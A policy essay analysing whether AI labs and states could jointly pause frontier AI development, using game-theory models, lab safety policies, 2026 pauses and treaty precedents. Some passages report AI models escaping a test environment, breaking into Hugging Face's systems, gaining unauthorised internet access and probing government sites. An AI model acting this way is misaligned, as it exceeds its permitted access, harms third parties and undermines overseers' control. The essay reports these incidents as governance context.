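AI developers could sign an agreement to hold back and then continue development in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises doubts about whether anyone could verify a moratorium and whether states would accept the monitoring that verification requires. Both doubts make developers less likely to found a club.

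In Gan's two-country model, one country leads by six months and both agree to pause. Deterring a secret advance requires enough monitoring to catch 32 percent of attempts in time. This makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of success.

Monitoring also takes up a larger share of the gain than running the organization did in the laboratory. In the 2009 game, the organization took up about 4 percent of the group's possible gain at the lower return. In Gan's example, monitoring takes up 57 percent of each country's gain at the start of the pause and 97 percent after 18 months. The cost rises because both countries keep adding chips while research is frozen. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need less than six. Gan calculates that cooperation can last until month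 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The exact dates depend on assumed payoffs, but the time to respond shrinks because computing power grows.

That is a problem for long pauses. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, with a pause in frontier development from 2035. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a possible safeguard in which the countries would destroy the computing capacity they had added since signing the deal if it broke down. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or they could build new data centers in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. If this worked, a country that left the agreement couldn't use the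 computing power it had built up during the pause, and the loss L would be smaller.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) usefully proposes testing such designs by how much the first country to defect raises its chance of winning the race. An agreement is more stable if that increase is small. It is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, since both sides then lose more when it collapses.

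Secrecy also affects whether companies hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies see each other's capabilities after a delay, they keep holding back at intermediate risk only if the delay is short enough.

### Do the other differences help or hurt?

Inequality between the players can make an agreement easier or harder to sustain. In Gan's two-country model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A clear gap in capability therefore makes an agreement easier to police. But if the leader also expects to win a larger share of control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating. When the leader expects 55 percent instead of half, cooperation is possible only until month 10.8, rather than month 18.9.

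Communication should help, since diplomats can bargain over terms, while the players in the 2009 experiment could not talk. Companies have less freedom to negotiate because agreeing with rivals to slow research may breach competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that governments create specific ways for labs to cooperate on safety. Gan's paper on the three labs suggests treating agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

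Side payments could make founding more likely by compensating a country or company that would otherwise stay out. But a party whose participation is essential would then have a reason to hold out for more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem about ending an agreement. If the limits can end only once a particular state has joined a shared AI project, that state gains considerable influence over how long they last.

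Benefits reserved for members should also help. In the experiments that Dannenberg and Gallier surveyed, most players eventually opted for institutions whose benefits went only to members. Outsiders would share in the lower risk of catastrophe that a restraint club brings, but the club can limit their access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that countries without certified rules for frontier AI should not be allowed to import advanced chips. This would address both free riding and rivalry, because it would make membership more valuable and slow down outsiders. It would do little to attract a country that can make its own chips.

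Irreversible outcomes mostly make founding an organization harder. Groups in the 2009 experiment needed several rounds to learn to found organizations, and they could recover from early failures because more rounds followed. States may not get a second attempt if an outsider gains a decisive lead or a catastrophe happens first. But the possibility of a permanent loss also makes an agreement more valuable to anyone who thinks that loss is likely.

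The players in the 2009 experiment knew what each contribution was worth, while AI developers and governments disagree about whether restraint is a public good. Semafor reports that Plan A drew criticism from accelerationists, who favor faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. If one of four players believes that each contributed point returns 0.2 points to every player instead of 0.4, that player expects to earn 15.50 points in the grand organization and 20 without one, and so votes no. Under a unanimity rule, that single vote prevents the organization from forming.

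### Should a club start without everyone?

The best argument for starting a club with only some of the players is that advanced chips come from few sources. If this keeps outsiders from catching up, members risk little by slowing down. In a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to American technology. According to an analysis in that paper, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

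Gan's two-country model supports this argument under one important assumption. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research while the follower races, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. A mutual 12-month pause lowers it to 27 percent, so the follower's participation adds little. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge would let the leader pause for about 15 months and lower the risk to 18 percent.

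The assumption is that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side, for example by using its AI for defense. If the follower's development is still dangerous after the leader finishes, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The value of a partial club therefore depends heavily on whether its members could later protect the world from outsiders.

How the members slow down also matters. In the model, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk makes the leader's own development safer but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling delays the leader near the end, when AI is most capable and dangerous, and so gives the follower time to catch up at that stage. Spreading the delay over the whole period while moving computing power into safety research lowers the global risk to 41 percent. A badly designed limit on only some AI developers could therefore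 make everyone less safe, whereas a member's contribution in the laboratory always helps the group.

Labs also get around chip controls. Chinese labs have remained close to the frontier despite having far less hardware, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggling and to the use of American chips in foreign data centers. If outsiders stay close, members may lose too much by holding back for a partial club to be worthwhile.

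Excluded states might respond by racing harder. Belfield raises this concern about national AI projects, which other countries could see as a security threat, and prefers a partnership between the United States and its allies. But a rival could feel threatened by an alliance too. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, describes Anthropic's chief executive as advocating an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls against autocracies. The members of such an alliance could use their lead either to slow down or to race, so it would be a restraint club only if they accepted limits on their own development.

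Supporters of partial clubs may answer that others can join later. Under Plan A, the agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. A club founded by these two countries would face far less outside competition than one that left either out. According to the interview with Kokotajlo, about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare.

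Waiting for latecomers is risky. *A short summary of AI 2040* warns that a permanent pause would probably collapse within years or decades and that a longer pause gives covert projects more time to succeed. The Hamburg experiment suggests that people are less willing to join when they know the others may settle for a smaller organization. If a partial club makes outsiders safer without their having to hold back themselves, they have little reason to join later. Access to chips could give them a reason, but only while the members still control something outsiders need.

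## Do AI companies and governments make restraint depend on others joining?

Several leading AI companies make some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each include such conditions in their published policies on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Governments have committed themselves to less. The United States and China discussed AI in September and November 2026, but neither announced a binding limit on its development. If they ever negotiate one, they will have to decide who must join before it takes effect, and older treaties show that this decision can matter a great deal.

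### What the companies' policies make conditional

Anthropic used to promise restraint whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. People disagree about how unconditional the promise was, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers made no similar promises.

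Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), effective July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

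The new policy does contain commitments that rivals' conduct can trigger. The table sets them beside the corresponding passages in the other two policies.

| Policy | If rivals do this | The company does this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None will soon have a comparable model | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All those with comparable models can make such an argument | Matches or exceeds their precautions, and delays if necessary |
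| Anthropic, July 2026 | One takes a clearly better precaution at similar cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but may not delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | May judge that its own release adds little risk |

Anthropic's first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The second commitment is close to all or nothing, because a single careless rival at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from it. The reason seems to be fear of rivals more than resentment of free riders, since the first commitment requires Anthropic to wait only while it leads and nobody can overtake it. However, a company also has commercial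 reasons to describe its interests this way. Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other cases, even alone, but it doesn't require this.

OpenAI's requirements apply from the outset, but OpenAI can loosen them in response to a rival's conduct. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions resemble the notice that countries give before they leave a treaty, except that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

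That wording may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A month later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs wrote that, at a minimum, OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. This minimum does not depend on what rivals do.

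Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good." It adds that some precautions protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. The February 2025 version went further, warning that Google DeepMind's own adoption of such precautions might depend on what others did. The overview of the current version, published on April 17, 2026, does not contain that warning.

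Google DeepMind still considers what rivals have released when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If similar models with few safeguards are already public, another one adds little risk. This reasoning may be right for each release taken alone. But if every company applies it, each release makes the next look less risky, and no company has a reason to be the first to add a costly safeguard.

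Conditional promises like these don't create an organization. Suppose every developer adopted Anthropic's second commitment. Each would have to keep its strong safeguards if all of them had such safeguards, but none would have to start if none did. Both situations are stable, just as a unanimous yes and a unanimous no were both equilibria of the vote in the 2009 game. In that game, though, a successful vote bound all the members at once, and AI companies have nobody to do this for them. Each has to judge its rivals' precautions from outside, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions applies. The second condition also becomes harder to meet as more companies reach the frontier, just as unanimous votes were harder to win in larger groups.

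### Would they pause if everyone else did?

Executives have mostly said in public that they would show restraint if others did. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development jointly. Fortune (2026) reported that it would back a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*, the company did not promise to pause unless other labs verifiably did the same. The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* quotes its argument that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would only change who was in front.

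The June proposal's condition of "multiple labs" is a lower bar than the "all competitors" in Anthropic's own policy. A club of three large labs might satisfy the proposal even if a fourth stayed out. Anthropic hasn't made clear which condition would apply.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has expressed openness to a pause that applied to everyone, according to the website *What's Happening Now*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of slowing the whole field. By July 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that Altman backed shared standards in September but added that pacing development did not mean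 stopping it.

Employees have taken a similar position. In July, 1,224 people at frontier labs signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier," which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to support international efforts to pace development. They say no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure," Axios reported. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of them don't want a pause now but want the option of one later.

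OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is a partial exception. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to Outlook Business, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become more common until shared standards exist, so he does not want companies to wait for an agreement.

Widespread willingness to pause AI development "if everyone does" is weak evidence that a club would form. In the 2009 experiment, players offered to join far more often than their groups founded an organization. Offering carried little risk, because a participant could still vote no. An executive who favors a conditional pause risks even less, since the statement starts no procedure that could end in an obligation.

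The laboratory players also knew exactly what they were offering, while the terms of a pause are still undecided. Anthropic acknowledges that a pause would need rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who oversees it. On November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed common safety thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. But the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

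Some politicians have urged the labs to go beyond statements and negotiate. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers asked all frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They wanted the framework in addition to regulation. The request leaves open what willing labs should do if another refuses.

### A pause and a code that did not wait for everyone

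OpenAI has shown restraint without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In August 2026, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One of its models had earlier escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources toward safety, and Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20 percent extra computing.

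A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of the pause within hours of learning that OpenAI agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

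These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage alone. But OpenAI didn't found an organization or bind anyone else. It kept the right to resume at any time and used the pause partly to repair its own containment. OpenAI itself gets much of the benefit of that repair, because a company whose models break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, regulation and losing customers. In the laboratory game, the nearest equivalent is a player who contributes some points even though no organization exists, as many players did.

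A short pause doesn't contradict the models of racing either. Under Gan's assumed numbers, a racing lab accepts an eleven-day delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by as little as about 0.03. A lab that has just seen a model escape could easily expect fixing the fault to lower hazard by that much, and still refuse to stop for a year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also went ahead without everyone. After the European Commission published it in July 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other large Western developers signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. From the signatures alone, the code would seem to be the kind of partial organization that laboratory groups usually refuse.

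The law behind the code matters more than the signatures. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Meta has to meet those duties whether or not it signs, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Because a company that doesn't sign escapes only some of the code's details, the signatories had much less reason to fear being exploited. Signing also gave them a simpler way to satisfy regulators. In the terms used earlier for enforcement bodies, the EU imposed the rules and let companies choose how to comply.

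The code also links its signatories' obligations. They commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which means meeting and exceeding best practice, according to METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models. When a leading developer improves its precautions, the standard for the others can therefore rise. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, a careless rival can lower the standard. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that aligns its practices with the European code and a California law.

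Neither case tests whether companies would voluntarily form a group to restrain themselves, because the pause had no other members and the code had a government behind it. But the cases do suggest that companies will make short repairs that protect themselves, and follow rules that a state can enforce on holdouts, even without everyone's consent. The EU can enforce such rules because companies want to sell in Europe. No authority has comparable power over both the United States and China.

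### What did governments agree to in 2026?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

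None of this obliges either country to slow development. An incident channel requires little sacrifice, because both sides benefit from avoiding a misunderstanding and neither gives up computing power. A promise of human control could require more, but only if the two governments defined it and let each other verify compliance. So far the two countries have talked but have not voted on forming an organization to enforce restraint.

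On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact." It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain's own binding rules would therefore come after an agreement that depends on other countries, although Britain is not refusing to act until they do.

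The compact is still a proposal, and the G20 has no power to enforce its declarations. The G20 has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, and works by consensus, so one member can block a text. Hosts usually respond by weakening the text until nobody objects. The groups in Magdeburg did something similar when the lowest proposal set everyone's minimum. The G20 also doesn't include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

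### How treaties decide who must join first

Treaties often specify which countries, or how many, must ratify before the obligations begin. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has one of the strictest such clauses. It takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still hasn't taken effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified.

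In the experiments, a strict rule works because blocking the organization hurts the person who blocks it. This is mostly not true of the test ban treaty, because the countries that support it have refrained from testing anyway and have built a worldwide network to detect explosions. By 2025, North Korea was the only country that had openly tested a nuclear weapon in this century. A government can therefore withhold ratification and still get most of the benefit, which restores the temptation to free ride that the clause removed on paper.

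The list also provoked resistance. India did not want the treaty in its final form, and in 1996 it objected that the clause put pressure on a decision that was India's alone. The experiments were designed so that every player gained from the public good, but a list of 44 states is likely to include some that expect to lose.

The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol set two numerical thresholds for it to take effect, instead of listing the countries that had to ratify it. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36 percent, refused to ratify in 2001. The other industrialized countries could still meet the emissions threshold, but only if Russia, with 17 percent, ratified.

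Unlike a pivotal player in the laboratory, who could only say yes or no, a pivotal country can demand concessions before it joins, as Russia did. In 2001, other countries agreed to raise the credit Russia could claim for its forests from about 17.6 to 33 million tons of carbon a year. In 2004, the European Union agreed on terms with Russia for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, which raised the share from 44 to 62 percent, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

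Kyoto is also evidence that states sometimes accept limits without everyone joining, since dozens of countries bound themselves while the largest industrialized emitter stayed out. Their reasons for going ahead may not carry over to AI. Russia's emissions had collapsed after 1990, so it could meet its target with little effort. And a country that stays out and burns more coal doesn't gain the power to dominate the members, as one that stays out of an AI agreement might.

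Treaties on AI vary in the same way. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, opened for signature in 2024, needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. The low threshold makes sense because each country mainly protects people at home from misuse of AI, so members lose little if others stay out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, published a draft agreement in 2025 with far heavier obligations. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Other countries could join. Members would restrict outsiders' access to chips and could act against a dangerous project in a country that hadn't joined. The plan thus depends on both the United States and China joining, and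 on pressure against everyone else. Its proponents accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, which is a large concession.

### Which clause would suit an AI agreement?

An AI agreement could require every listed party to ratify it, require ratification by enough parties to pass some threshold, or begin with a few founders and admit others later.

| Founding clause | Closest treaty | Who can prevent it from taking effect | Main risk |
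|---|---|---|---|
| All named parties | Nuclear test ban | Any party on the list | One refusal blocks everyone |
| A critical subset | Kyoto Protocol | Only parties too large to replace | Others wait for the threshold to be met without them |
| Staged accession | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The founders | Outsiders put off joining |

The experiments best support naming all parties, because players joined more readily when nobody could benefit from an organization by staying outside it. But the list has to be short. If an agreement names two parties that decide independently, and each is 80 percent likely to ratify, there is a 64 percent chance that both will. With 44 parties, each would have to be 99 percent likely to ratify for the same chance that all of them will.

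Negotiators could use rivalry to decide which countries must join before an agreement takes effect. If the members would lose too much to a particular outsider, they will refuse to go ahead without it anyway, so requiring that country to join rules out only agreements that would have failed. This probably applies to the United States and China. Requiring a country that is years behind to join would give it a veto and add little safety.

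Refusing to join must also leave a country worse off. If the United States and its allies slowed down while they waited for China to ratify, China would already have much of what the agreement offered, as the holdouts from the test ban do. A strict clause therefore works better if nobody slows down before it takes effect. That is uncomfortable advice when delaying restraint is dangerous, and it conflicts with pauses like OpenAI's.

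People in Hamburg became less willing to join when a critical subset, three of four, was enough. A rule that any three of five leading AI powers must join gives each of them a reason to wait for the others. A rule based on computing power gives them unequal weight. A country with 15 percent of the world's AI computing power is indispensable only if the threshold is above 85 percent, in which case it can bargain as Russia did. With a lower threshold, the agreement can take effect without the country, which may then prefer to stay outside.

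Letting countries join a treaty in stages has worked before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 other countries had ratified it. China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. An AI agreement might not be able to wait 22 years for a major power. The Hamburg groups that had a second chance with a lower threshold also reached full membership less often at the first attempt. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the second chance offered the same four people an easier deal, whereas a staged treaty can keep its demands on the founders fixed and leave only less important parties for later.

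An agreement can therefore combine these clauses. The United States and China would both have to ratify before either had to slow down, with no fallback that allowed one to start alone. Other countries could join later and would receive chips and other benefits only as members. As in the experiments, the founders could not free ride, and no other country could veto the agreement. No founding clause can make this work if either founder would rather race.

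Founders would also need to decide what happens if someone outside catches up. Anthropic has pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The best-known of these, signed in 1987, bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. It took effect once both had ratified it, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The United States left in 2019, mainly over alleged Russian violations, but American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.
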